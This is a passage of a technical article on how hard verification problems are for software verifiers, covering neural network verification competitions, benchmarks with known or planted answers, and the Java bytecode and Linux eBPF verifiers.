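| Error correction | 80 | 5.9% |
| Control, trained by reinforcement learning | 296 | 3% |
| Probability density | 35 | 0% |

The last two categories come from the competition for specialised verifiers. Their networks have 64 to 512 neurons and are among the smaller ones in that competition. Only CBMC solved any of the control instances, 80 in all.

Even CBMC's lead may partly reflect lucky guesses, which Manino and colleagues say they can't rule out. Of its 371 correct verdicts, 305 were "unsafe", but it also gave 121 wrong "unsafe" verdicts. Half the instances are unsafe, so a tool that reports a fault whenever the result is uncertain will often be right. Across all the tools, nearly all wrong verdicts came within seconds, while correct ones were spread over the full 900 seconds.

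The networks that encode formulas show how much a verifier's success depends on the form of the problem. ESBMC solved all 12 instances with five variables, four with eight and none with 13 or more. Yet 13 variables allow only 8,192 assignments, which the case-splitting tool could try in about eight seconds.

The unsatisfiable formulas also have short resolution proofs. The team's generator starts with the contradiction "$x$ and not $x$" and repeatedly replaces some clause $C$ with ($C$ or $y$) and ($C$ or not $y$). One resolution step undoes each replacement, so a formula with 78 clauses has a proof of 77 steps. But the verifier receives each formula as a C program that multiplies and adds floating-point inputs that can each take any value between 0 and 1, and this arithmetic hides the easy logical problem.

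### No verifier is best everywhere

UAutomizer won the overall ranking for C programs at SV-COMP 2024, with 11 wrong answers on about 30,000 instances. On the 912 instances of NeuroCodeBench 2.0, the same version gave 12 wrong answers and 36 right ones. Its success in the competition didn't carry over to this kind of program, which made up only a small part of the competition set.

Rankings also vary within the competition. SV-COMP (2026) lists CPAchecker as the winner for reachability (whether a program can call an error function) and Symbiotic as the winner for memory safety. *Algorithm Selection for Software Verification using Graph Neural Networks* (Leeson and Dwyer, 2022) reports that nearly 10% of the 15,000 instances in an earlier edition could each be solved by only one verifier. Nineteen of the 20 tools for C solved at least four instances that no other tool could.

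Leeson and Dwyer illustrate the reason with two nearly identical programs. Both set $x=0$ and $y=1$ and contain a loop that runs while $x$ is 0. The first program adds 2 to $x$ inside the loop and 1 to $y$ after it, so the loop runs once and the final check, $x=y$, succeeds. The second program swaps the two additions, so $x$ stays 0 and the loop never ends. Both programs are safe, the second because it never reaches the check. A bounded model checker easily verifies the first program, but no finite number of loop passes is enough to verify the second.

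Since no tool is best for both, Leeson and Dwyer trained a neural network, Graves, to choose a verifier for each program from a graph of its structure. On their test set, Graves verified 9% more programs than the best single verifier. *Predicting Rankings of Software Verification Competitions* (Czech, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2017) had already predicted whole rankings from program structure with fairly high accuracy. It also gave an example where its method must fail, a pair of programs the method can't tell apart because they differ only in which variables the final check compares. One is hard for tools that can't work out what stays true throughout the loop, while the other contains an error that tools can find by following the loop a few times.

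Both methods learned from SV-COMP results, so they can help a user whose program resembles one in the SV-COMP collection. But before 2023 that collection had no category for neural network code, so the methods would have had little basis for choosing a verifier for it.

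## Neural network verifiers on competition networks and on built ones

Specialised neural network verifiers work directly on a network's arithmetic and can handle much larger networks than the verifiers for C code. The main competition for these tools, VNN-COMP, has taken place every year since 2020. The latest edition had 3,618 instances (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). For most of them, nobody knows the right answer independently of the tools. Two research groups have therefore built networks for which they fixed the answer in advance. On some of these networks, the tools ranked very differently than on older benchmarks, and on others, leading tools reported unsafe networks as safe.

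### Robustness and unstable neurons

The most common property is robustness. Suppose a network correctly puts an image $x_0$ into class $y$. It does this by computing a score $f_k$ for every class $k$ and choosing the highest. The network is robust at $x_0$ with radius $\varepsilon$ if class $y$ still has the highest score whenever each pixel value changes by at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_{k\ne y}\,\bigl(f_y(x)-f_k(x)\bigr)>0\quad\text{for all } x \text{ with } |x_i-x_{0,i}|\le\varepsilon .$$

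The left side is called the margin. An image in this range whose margin is zero or negative is a counterexample. Most tools first search for a counterexample with an attack, which starts from many points and follows the slope of the margin downwards. If the attack fails, the tool has to prove that no counterexample exists.

Many networks consist mainly of ReLU units, which compute a weighted sum $z$ of their inputs and output $\max(z,0)$. A unit is on if $z$ is positive and off otherwise. Once a verifier fixes every unit as on or off, the network becomes a linear formula, which is easy to check. A unit is stable if it is on for all permitted inputs or off for all of them, and unstable otherwise. *N* unstable units allow up to $2^N$ on/off patterns, and the verification problem is NP-complete.

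Verifiers try to avoid most of these patterns with a relaxation. If an unstable unit's sum $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$, its output is at least 0, at least $z$, and at most $u(z-l)/(u-l)$. The verifier replaces the unit with these three linear conditions and quickly computes a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the network is robust. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the relaxation also allows combinations of values that the real network can't produce.

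In that case the verifier uses branch and bound, which *Learning to Split* (2025) describes as a tree of case splits. The verifier picks an unstable unit and treats "on" and "off" as separate problems. Each has fewer possible inputs and therefore tighter bounds. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every branch or found a counterexample.

*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) works through an example with four hidden units, in which the first output should always exceed the second. The verifier subtracts the second output's upper bound from the first output's lower bound and needs a positive result. It first gets −0.166. Better bounds then show that one unit, whose sum had seemed to range from −0.16 to 0.9, never has a negative sum. That leaves three unstable units and 8 on/off patterns instead of 16, but the result is still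 negative, at −0.094. The verifier then splits another unit. With that unit off, the result is 0.0001, which settles four of the eight patterns at once. With it on, the result is −0.0941, so the verifier has to split again.

The number of splits plays the same role as $k$ for the case-splitting tool, and a network's size says little about it.

### From ACAS Xu to networks trained for verification

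The best-known early benchmark, ACAS Xu, consists of 45 small networks that tell an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The verifier of that time, Reluplex, tried to repair violated ReLU conditions one by one. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that it split a unit into its two cases only after too many failed repairs. In 2025 the competition allowed 116 seconds for each of the same 186 instances.

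At the other extreme, VNN-COMP includes VGGNet16, a network with 138 million parameters. Some of the properties to be verified allow changes to only a single pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. Changing one pixel moves most of the sums inside the network only slightly, so only a few units can switch on or off. A verifier can therefore prove such a property for a very large network while perhaps handling only a small $k$.

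In 2021, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* put the limit for verifiers based on constraint solving at around a hundred thousand ReLU units. It said that going further would take better algorithms or networks that are easier to verify. Kai Xiao and colleagues had already tried the second approach in 2019 by adding a reward for stable units to the training objective.

This is a sensible approach for engineers who can choose their network, much as airports use standard routes that prevent deadlocks. But it also means that a benchmark set can consist of networks that suit the tools. Several VNN-COMP benchmarks are of this kind:

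- The team behind the verifier α,β-CROWN trained its image classifiers for the CIFAR100 benchmark with CROWN, an earlier version of the bounds that the verifier computes.
- The same team made its vision transformers shallow and narrow and replaced one standard type of layer, because transformers are hard to verify.
- For a benchmark on object detection, it replaced the main part of the YOLOv2 network with a much smaller one.
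- Two of the three training methods in the CORA benchmark, which comes from the developers of the verifier CORA, aim to make verification easier.

The proposers describe these choices openly, and without them many instances would probably have been too hard for every tool. But the results are weak evidence of how the tools would perform on networks trained only for accuracy.

Teams that enter the competition propose many of the benchmarks and also vote on which ones count in the main ranking. The 2025 results give little sign that this favoured the strongest team. Under one of the two scoring rules that the organisers tried, α,β-CROWN scored the full 100 points on each of the 16 main benchmarks, so it was best or tied for best even on those its rivals had proposed. The field may also have settled on one approach. Kaulen and colleagues note that the best tools "seem to converge" on computing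 linear bounds on graphics processors and combining them with branch and bound. Comparing these tools with one another won't reveal a weakness that they all share.

### Harder versions of existing problems

GDVB, a benchmark generator that Dong Xu, David Shriver and colleagues published in 2020, varies features such as a network's architecture and number of inputs. Its developers found that verifiers' performance depends on these features. Duong and colleagues used a new benchmark set based on GDVB, along with existing sets, to test VeriStable, a verifier that looks for newly stable units after every split. They report that it solved 12 times as many problems as NeuralSAT, the verifier it extends. Such a factor depends heavily on the choice of problems, since no tool could solve even 1.2 times as many as NeuralSAT on a set where NeuralSAT already solves 90%.

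In 2025, Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen argued that many benchmarks no longer distinguish between modern verifiers because the instances are either too easy or too hard. Their program, Relusplitter, makes existing instances harder. It takes a network and a property and turns stable units into unstable ones without changing what the network computes.

A simple identity shows how this is possible. Suppose the sum $z$ of some unit always lies between 1 and 3, so the unit is always on. For every $z$,

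$$z = 2+\mathrm{ReLU}(z-2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2-z).$$

One can therefore insert two new units that compute the right-hand side and pass the result to the original unit, which receives the same number as before. Both are unstable, since $z$ can be above or below 2. Doing this to 20 stable units adds 40 unstable ones without changing the network's output for any input.

The modification doesn't change whether the property holds, so any extra difficulty comes from how the network is written. Multipliers likewise became harder to verify when synthesis programs rearranged their gates. VNN-COMP now includes instances from Relusplitter, some based on ACAS Xu, and in 2025 it gave verifiers three times as long for the modified versions.

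In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) point out two limitations of the method. It makes instances harder in only one way, and it takes the correct answer from the original benchmark. We therefore know whether the harder version is robust only if we know whether the original network is.

### Pairs of neurons that are never both off

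Troxell and colleagues built networks that are robust by construction. One of their designs uses pairs of neurons, and a small version has a single input $x$ between −1 and 1:

$$r(x)=\max\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.1),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(-x+0.1)\bigr).$$

The sums $x+0.1$ and $-x+0.1$ always add up to 0.2, so at least one of them is 0.1 or more. This means $r(x)$ is never below 0.1. If $r(x)$ is the score of the correct class and all other classes score 0, the network is robust.

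If a verifier bounds each neuron separately, each sum ranges from −0.9 to 1.1, so either neuron can be off. The verifier can then prove only that $r(x)$ is at least 0, but the margin has to be positive. Splitting both neurons into cases shows that they can't both be off and that the other three cases all give at least 0.1.

Suppose a network has 20 such pairs, each with its own input, and the score of the correct class is the smallest of the 20 results. The 40 unstable neurons have $2^{40}$ on/off patterns, which the case-splitting tool would take 35 years to check. Excluding the patterns in which both neurons of any pair are off leaves $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, which would still take 40 days. But the smallest result is at least 0.1 exactly when every pair's result is at least 0.1. A verifier that used this fact could check each pair separately, with four cases per pair, and finish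 after 80 cases.

A better relaxation can settle a single pair without splitting. A ReLU's output is never less than its input, so the two outputs are at least $x+0.1$ and $-x+0.1$. The larger output is at least the average of these two bounds, which is 0.1 because $x$ cancels out. A verifier can derive this bound if it keeps its bounds as expressions in $x$, but not if it reduces them to plain numbers at every step. With many pairs, it also has to bound the minimum, where it can lose precision again. Verifiers therefore probably differ widely on these networks, depending on how each computes its bounds.

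The networks that Troxell and colleagues tested have 100 inputs and 2 to 128 pairs. The sums in a pair are

$$z_1=\gamma+w\cdot(x-x_0),\qquad z_2=\gamma-w\cdot(x-x_0),$$

for some direction $w$ and a number $\gamma>0$. They add up to $2\gamma$, so the larger one is always at least $\gamma$. Both neurons are unstable as long as $\gamma$ is smaller than $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $w$.

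### Five verifiers on 225 robust instances

The paired-neuron design is one of nine in VeriStress-GT, a program that generates benchmarks. In another design, the first layers map the whole permitted input range to a single point, so the rest of the network can be any size without affecting robustness. In a third, every layer shrinks the differences between inputs. In a fourth, the program starts with a small, fully connected ReLU network, computes the smallest input change that would alter the answer, and sets the radius to be verified just below it.

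Troxell and colleagues ran five leading verifiers on 225 instances with a 600-second limit. They also used two older VNN-COMP benchmarks, MNIST_fc and oval21, with a 360-second limit. The table shows how many instances each verifier solved. A dash means the verifier doesn't support that kind of network, so it isn't a failure to prove robustness.

| Instances | Total | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
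| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paired neurons | 14 | 13 | 2 | 6 | 14 | – |
| Just below the exact radius | 31 | 19 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 24 |
| Worst case at a corner of the range | 22 | 19 | 12 | 19 | 19 | – |
| Paired image filters | 46 | 36 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 31 |
| Range mapped to one point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Shrinking layers | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Linear attention | 18 | 18 | – | 18 | – | – |
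| Softmax attention | 17 | 17 | – | 17 | 17 | – |
| Polynomial networks | 22 | 16 | – | 11 | 0 | – |
| MNIST_fc (older) | 90 | 41 | 38 | 35 | 47 | 37 |
| oval21 (older) | 30 | 15 | 20 | 18 | 8 | 3 |

PyRAT solved all 14 paired-neuron instances, in 21 seconds on average, but only 8 of the 30 in oval21. Marabou solved 2 of the paired-neuron instances but 20 of those in oval21, more than any other verifier. Someone who compared the two only on oval21 would choose Marabou, which would be a bad choice for networks with many paired neurons.

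Troxell and colleagues don't explain PyRAT's success on the pairs. PyRAT may have succeeded because it relies on zonotopes, which are sets that record how different values depend on the same inputs. A verifier needs this information for $x$ to cancel out. This can't be the whole explanation, since α,β-CROWN solved 13 of the 14 with a different kind of bound.

Such reversals also occur outside specially built networks. A chapter of a Leiden thesis, *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, found that the top verifiers complement one another, with none consistently ahead. In the 2022 competition, for example, nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many instances that the other couldn't.

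The experiment is limited by its hardware and by two small samples, of 14 and 30 instances. All five verifiers ran on ordinary processors, whereas several of them, including α,β-CROWN, use graphics processors in the competition, so these counts may understate what they can do. Every verifier solved all 50 instances with shrinking layers, so the tools differed there only in average time, which ranged from 2 seconds for nnenum to 232 seconds for NeuralSAT.

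The answers also vary in certainty. For paired neurons, a short proof on paper establishes the answer. For the 22 polynomial networks, Troxell and colleagues searched numerically from 50 random starting points for a point where the classification changes, and kept the network if they found none. This makes robustness likely but doesn't prove it. The exact radius in the second row comes from an optimisation program, which has rounding errors, and some instances use 99.99% of that radius.

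### The difficulty profile

A timeout doesn't tell a developer what went wrong. Troxell and colleagues therefore describe each instance by five numbers that anyone can estimate without running a verifier:

1. The smallest margin found by sampling inputs. A small one means that the network is close to failing.
2. The interval gap, which measures how much a very simple relaxation loses. If $M$ is the smallest sampled margin and $L$ the lower bound from the relaxation, the gap is roughly $(M-L)/|M|$.
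3. The share of unstable neurons.
4. The number of different slopes that the margin has at the sampled points, on a logarithmic scale.
5. The effective number of inputs that affect the margin. It is about 1 if a single input matters and about $r$ if $r$ inputs matter equally.

For the single pair above, the true minimum is 0.1 and the simple relaxation gives 0, so the interval gap is 1. With two pairs, the network also has to compute a minimum, which it can do with $\min(a,b)=a-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$. If it computes the maxima in a similar way, the simple relaxation only bounds each pair's result between 0 and 2.2. Its lower bound for the minimum is then $0-2.2=-2.2$, and the gap rises to 23.

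The profile helps distinguish kinds of timeouts. In MNIST_fc, the last 16 instances have an interval gap of at least 200,000, far above the rest, which suggests loose bounds are the main obstacle. Seven instances in oval21, each solved by at most two verifiers, have an effective number of inputs above 1,000, more than twice the highest value in MNIST_fc. On these, better bounds might help less than a better way to choose splits. The networks whose worst case is at a corner have almost no variety of slopes, yet verifiers slow down on them as the interval gap grows.

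The share of unstable neurons alone was an unreliable predictor of how often verifiers timed out. It had little effect when the effective number of inputs was small.

Troxell and colleagues chose the five measures from a much longer list and dropped many of the others because they correlated poorly with running times or timeouts. They don't claim that the five account for all the difficulty. The profile has yet to be tested as a predictor of timeouts on a new kind of network.

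### Scoring without the right answers

All 225 instances are meant to be safe, so they cannot reveal wrong "safe" verdicts, and a program that always answered "safe" would get a perfect score. Marabou wrongly reported five of the networks as unsafe, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances, the small deviations that a verifier ignores when it compares numbers.

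They found a more serious error in a separate test on non-robust networks. A robustness property fails if any wrong class can overtake the right one, so a verifier has to rule out each wrong class. One popular verifier, which the paper doesn't name, had a preliminary step that returned only the result for the last wrong class it checked. If an earlier class had a counterexample and the last one didn't, the verifier output "safe". Its developers have since fixed the error.

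VNN-COMP might not have caught this. Troxell and colleagues write that the competition settles disagreements by majority vote, but the written rules for 2025 and 2026 require a tool that reports a violation to prove it with a counterexample. If the counterexample is valid, all tools that answered "safe" are wrong, however many there are. If no tool produces a valid counterexample, "safe" counts as correct. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, but a wrong "safe" answer earns 10 points if no tool disproves it.

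In the 2023 benchmark of vision transformers, no participant could find a counterexample for any instance, and Marabou reported every instance as safe. Its result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that it used. The α,β-CROWN team had made the benchmark harder by removing easy instances, including those on which an attack found a counterexample. This also removed the instances most likely to expose a false safe verdict. The team now warns that this benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

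### Networks with hidden counterexamples

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, addressed this problem by training networks to fail at points known only to the testers. For each unsafe instance, they picked a random point near the edge of the permitted range. They then trained the network with two goals:

- At the chosen point, the network should give a wrong answer, but only by a small margin, since a large margin would make the point easier to find.
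- Everywhere else in the range, it should withstand attacks.

The goals conflict because training against a new attack often undid the resistance to earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept the attacks from the last 300 rounds of training and trained against all of them together. They then attacked each network again, from 1,000 starting points with 5,000 steps each and with a second set of attacks, and discarded every counterexample they found. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 counterexamples planted in 26 networks. The team also included an equal number of instances without a planted counterexample, so that developers couldn't assume every instance was unsafe.

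The counterexamples are hard to find because the regions where the network fails are tiny. In two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, changing each input by less than a thousandth, on average, was enough to restore a correct answer.

The tests covered four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds, and two of them were run with two splitting methods. Every "safe" verdict on the 206 instances is false.

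| Verifier | False safe verdicts | Networks affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | tanh units, vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | none |
| PyRAT | 0 | none |

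α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which contained a mistake about average pooling. A pooling layer moves a small window across the image and replaces the values inside it with their average. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width, so that neighbouring windows never overlap. When a network used a different step, the library gave wrong bounds without any warning. The developers fixed it after receiving the test cases. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to an external solver.

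α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came first and second in VNN-COMP 2025. If two leading verifiers agree that a network is safe, this looks like strong confirmation, but it is much weaker if both take their bounds from the same library. Counting how many tools agree would have made the pooling error look more trustworthy. To their credit, two of SoundnessBench's creators also work on α,β-CROWN, so they helped to expose an error in their own tool.

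The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they look. A verifier can't be wrong on instances it leaves unanswered, and PyRAT verified at most a quarter of the instances without planted counterexamples in two of the main groups of networks. Neither PyRAT nor the 2024 version of Marabou supports the vision transformers on which Marabou's 2023 version failed. The networks are also small, with 10 to 75 inputs. Zhou and colleagues chose this size because the verifiers would mostly time out on larger networks and the tests would reveal nothing.

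VNN-COMP has included a version of SoundnessBench since 2025, but all its instances are publicly described as unsafe. Although a tool still has to produce a counterexample to earn points, its developer could avoid every penalty by making it never answer "safe" on these files, and would learn nothing about the tool's reliability elsewhere. Penalties are harder to avoid this way on another benchmark, SAT ReLU. It encodes 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable logical formulas as networks, so the right answers are known but vary between instances.

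### A tolerance of one millionth

The VNN-COMP 2025 organisers found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another, because the two rounded differently. They therefore published two sets of results. The first required a counterexample to violate the property when the organisers ran it, with no tolerance, and the second also accepted counterexamples that fell short of a violation by up to a millionth. The table shows the number of incorrect results in the main ranking, including missing counterexamples.

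| Verifier | Exact check | Tolerance of one millionth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |

The tolerance changed the scoring of 433 "safe" answers from correct to incorrect, and NNV and nnenum swapped places in the overall ranking. Most of these answers came from SobolBox, which is unsound by design. It samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and answers "safe" if none of them violates the property. Without SobolBox, the number of incorrect results still rose from 7 to 58.

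Neither set of results is clearly correct. An exact check can reject a genuine counterexample because of rounding on the organisers' computer, while a tolerance can accept a false one and penalise a verifier that correctly proved the network safe. Ladner and colleagues explain that loosening the conditions changes the problem, so one verifier can be right about the original version and another about the looser one. Rounding errors can also lead verifiers to wrongly declare specially built networks safe.

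Under the 2026 rules, the input of a counterexample must lie exactly within the permitted range, and the organisers run the network on it with fixed software versions. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and every "safe" answer is wrong. If the output misses a violation by at most one ten-thousandth, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers don't penalise tools that answered "safe". This compromise is fairer to the tools, although two contradictory answers can both earn full points in borderline cases.

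The 2026 competition also had a new way to detect easy benchmarks. One of the organisers entered SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that runs an attack, computes bounds and never splits. It came ninth of 13. If it solves almost every instance in a benchmark, that benchmark is no longer useful for comparing modern verifiers. SuperSimple also uses auto_LiRPA, so its results can show which networks suit this kind of bound but can't serve as an independent check on the answers.

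The runner-up, vibecheck, came from a team at Stony Brook University that had Claude Code, an AI system, write it over two months. It combines most of the techniques that other verifiers use and ran on every benchmark. Building a competitive verifier has evidently become much easier. This makes tests with known answers more useful, because a new program can contain new mistakes even if its methods are well established.

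Certificates, or proofs of a verifier's "safe" answers, would make it less important who or what wrote the verifier. Kaulen and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal of the competition. Some verifiers can already produce them, but Zhou and colleagues point out that the methods for doing so are tied to particular verifiers and can't check the answers of most others.

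## Bytecode and kernel verifiers, which must expect hostile programs

A verifier that checks untrusted programs before they run has to handle some that are written to tie up the computer doing the checking, whereas nobody submits a network to VNN-COMP for that purpose. Two such verifiers are in wide use, the Java bytecode verifier and the eBPF verifier in the Linux kernel. Both now limit how much work they do and reject any program they can't show to be safe within that limit.

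### How the Java verifier works

A Java compiler produces bytecode, stored in class files, which a program called the Java Virtual Machine runs. Web browsers used to download and automatically start small bytecode programs called applets. *Verification of class Files*, a part of the Java specification, warns that a class file may come from "an adversary attempting to exploit the Java Virtual Machine". The verifier therefore checks, among other things, that every instruction receives data of the right type. Leroy (2003) explains in *Java Bytecode Verification* that an applet that could pass off an integer as a reference to an object could bypass the other protections.

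The verifier goes through the code tracking types instead of values. Suppose one branch stores an object of class B in a variable, another stores an object of class C, and both classes are kinds of A. Where the branches meet, the verifier records that the variable holds an A. If one branch had stored an integer and the other an object, it would mark the variable as unusable. A change like this can affect instructions that the verifier has already checked, so it repeats its pass over the whole method (a unit of Java code) until a pass changes nothing.

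The verifier needs only a few passes over an ordinary method. But Gal, Probst and Franz (2003), in *A Denial of Service Attack on the Java Bytecode Verifier*, showed that a method with $n$ instructions can need up to about $n$ passes, or $n^2$ steps. With 10,000 instructions, three passes take 30,000 steps, while the worst case takes 100 million. They wrote harmless, legal programs whose verification time grew quadratically. Verifying one method took about 40 seconds on a fast desktop computer of the time, and 20 such methods would have taken about 15 minutes. They tested virtual machines from several vendors, and all showed the same growth.

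Quadratic growth is mild compared with the blow-ups in earlier sections, but it was enough for an attack because nobody had limited the verifier's running time. Many browsers didn't let the user interrupt the verifier. The only protection was a rule, made for other reasons, that limits a method to 65,536 bytes.

Gal and colleagues considered limiting the number of passes but thought this arbitrary, since it might reject a useful program that was merely slow to verify. Two years later, in *Average Case vs. Worst Case*, Probst, Gal and Franz extended the warning to other systems tuned for average inputs, including compilers and processor cooling. They repeated that any time limit risks rejecting useful programs.

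### Shipping the types with the code

The other remedy is to have the compiler do the expensive part. It works out the types in advance and lists them in the file for every point where a jump can land. The list is called a stack map. The verifier then needs a single pass, and Oracle's *The class File Format* gives the rules:

- Where the verifier reaches a point with listed types, the types it has worked out must fit the listed ones. It continues with the listed types.
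- At a jump, the current types must fit those listed at the destination.
- Code that follows an unconditional jump must have listed types, or the verifier refuses the method.

In the example, the compiler lists A as the variable's type at the point where the branches meet. Both B and C fit A, so the verifier doesn't have to repeat any work. A false entry doesn't help an attacker, because if the list gave the type as B, the branch that stores a C would fail the check.

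Gal and colleagues noted that a Java machine for small devices already worked like this. They described stack maps as a special case of proof-carrying code, in which the supplier of a program also supplies a certificate of its safety and the receiver only has to check it. They weren't sure that Sun, the company behind Java, would adopt the idea, because older files had no stack maps. Sun did adopt it in Java 6, and by 2008 Eric's *A denial-of-service attack on the Java bytecode verifier* was describing the attack as one on the pre-Java 6 verifier.

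Java kept the old method for a while, though, for compatibility. The source code of OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java, lets classes in some older formats fall back to the old verifier if they fail the new check. Current browsers no longer support applets, according to Oracle's *JDK 26 Release Notes*.

### Following every path through a kernel program

eBPF lets people add small programs to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for example to filter network traffic. A mistake in such a program could crash the whole machine, so before the program runs, the kernel's verifier must establish that the program will access only permitted memory and will always finish. *AI Assisted Formal Verification of the DPDK eBPF Verifier* (2026), a talk about another verifier for the same kind of program, gives the design rule that the verifier must be sound but may reject unusual valid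 programs.

The kernel's verifier walks through the program and keeps a record, called a state, of what each register may contain, such as a pointer or a number between 0 and 800. At an "if", it follows one branch and saves the other for later. Twenty "if" statements in a row can create $2^{20}$ paths, which is more than a million.

The verifier avoids most of that work through state pruning. It saves its state at certain instructions, and if a later path reaches one of them with an equivalent state, it skips the rest of that path. The slides *State Pruning* (2025), from the Linux Plumbers Conference, show a six-instruction program with one "if", whose branches meet at the fourth instruction. Without pruning, the verifier processes nine instructions because it goes through the last three twice. With pruning, it can stop when it reaches the fourth instruction a second time.

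A branch therefore adds little work for the verifier unless its outcome still matters later in the program, or seems to. In 2016 the kernel developer Daniel Borkmann described programs in which leftover data in a few memory slots made states look different, although the rest of the program never used those slots. This could nearly double the verifier's work.

Pruning now makes up about 15% of the verifier, according to the Linux Plumbers Conference's *Making Sense of State Pruning* (2025), and developers have tuned its many heuristics over a decade of trial and error. If pruning works poorly, the verifier refuses programs it could have accepted. Worse, a bug in pruning can make the verifier remove code it wrongly considers unreachable.

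### The limit and its history

The verifier counts every instruction it processes, including repeats, and rejects the program when the count reaches a limit, which is one million on recent kernels (pchaigno, 2025, *test verifier changes on cilium bpf programs*). A program with twenty branches exceeds this limit if the verifier has to check every combination of their outcomes.

The limit on how many instructions the verifier would process used to be much lower. Programs could contain at most 4,096 instructions, and the verifier would process up to 32,000 while checking them. In 2016 Borkmann raised this limit to 64,000 because real programs of about 2,000 instructions easily reached it. Extreme, specially made programs that needed more than 300,000 would still fail. The limit later rose to 96,000, and *Increase complexity limit to 128k* (Cree, 2017) raised it again. The verifier had begun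 to track values in more detail, which made pruning less effective, and without the increase some programs that had always passed would have failed. Cree hoped to lower the limit again later.

In 2019, Starovoitov made the verifier about 20 times faster and raised its limit to a million instructions, but conceded that it still suffered from "its brute force algorithm". In *Did you know?*, qmonnet (2023) explains that the 4,096-instruction cap was also removed, except for users without administrator rights.

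A limit on the number of instructions protects the machine only if the verifier processes each one quickly. Before the improvements of 2019, specially made programs could take several seconds to verify while staying under the limit, according to Starovoitov's *Increase complexity limit and maximum program size*. Afterwards, a typical machine could process a million instructions in a tenth of a second, whatever the program looked like. The instruction count also didn't reflect the time the verifier spent searching through stored states, and a hostile program could make it store a great many. An earlier change, Starovoitov's *Add per-insn complexity limit*, allowed only 64 stored states per instruction, so such a program reached the main limit sooner.

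That change made the verifier process slightly more instructions on programs from Cilium, a widely used networking project. Developers still use Cilium's programs to measure how much work a change adds for the verifier. This is sensible because many people depend on those programs, but the limit and the heuristics have come to suit programs like them.

### Safe programs that the verifier refuses

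The old limit had strange effects. Starovoitov reports that adding debugging statements sometimes made the verifier accept a program, and removing code could make it refuse one. Some applications tried to load a program, lowered a constant in it if the kernel refused, and tried again until the kernel accepted it.

The higher limit didn't end such workarounds. In *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) collected 72 changes that developers of Cilium and two other projects had made to get safe programs past the verifier. The most common change, made in 27 cases, was to split or simplify a program to stay within the verifier's limits. In 22 cases, developers got the compiler to produce instructions that the verifier could analyze, and in 15 they rearranged the code so that the verifier could track values. Nine cases were due to bugs in the verifier.

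One system that speeds up a popular data cache conceptually needed two eBPF programs, but its developers had to split it into seven and restrict how much data it could handle. The limit has risen since, but loops remain a problem because the verifier follows them pass by pass, so two nested loops of 1,000 passes each require it to follow a million passes. Zingerman (2026), in *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier*, says developers currently have to rewrite natural loops into special patterns, and proposes a way to verify ordinary loops without following every pass.

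PREVAIL, a separate eBPF verifier from 2019, uses abstract interpretation to avoid the explosion of paths. Where two paths meet, it combines their states into one that covers both, much as the Java verifier replaced B and C with A. After 20 "ifs" in a row, it has one combined state instead of a million.

But combining states loses information. Suppose one branch prepares to write 800 bytes at the start of an 800-byte buffer, and the other prepares to write nothing at its end. Both writes are safe, but if the verifier keeps only a range for each number, the starting point and the length can each be anything from 0 to 800 after the branches meet, and the write could apparently reach byte 1,600. To avoid this, the verifier must record that the two numbers add up to 800. PREVAIL has its own way of describing states and runs offline, according to *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap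 in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026). In *Keel*, Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026) consider descriptions that relate variables to one another impractical inside the kernel because they take too long to compute and need too much extra code.

The kernel's verifier can make the same mistake on a single path, as an example from Cai and colleagues shows. A program writes two records into an 800-byte buffer, one after the other. The first takes up $u$ bytes, so the second starts at byte $u$ and may take up at most $800-u$. It can't go past the end, because

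$$u+(800-u)=800.$$

But the verifier gives $u$ and $800-u$ separate ranges, both from 0 to 800. It adds the ranges, gets a maximum of 1,600 and rejects the program. Some neural network verifiers fail on paired neurons for the same reason.

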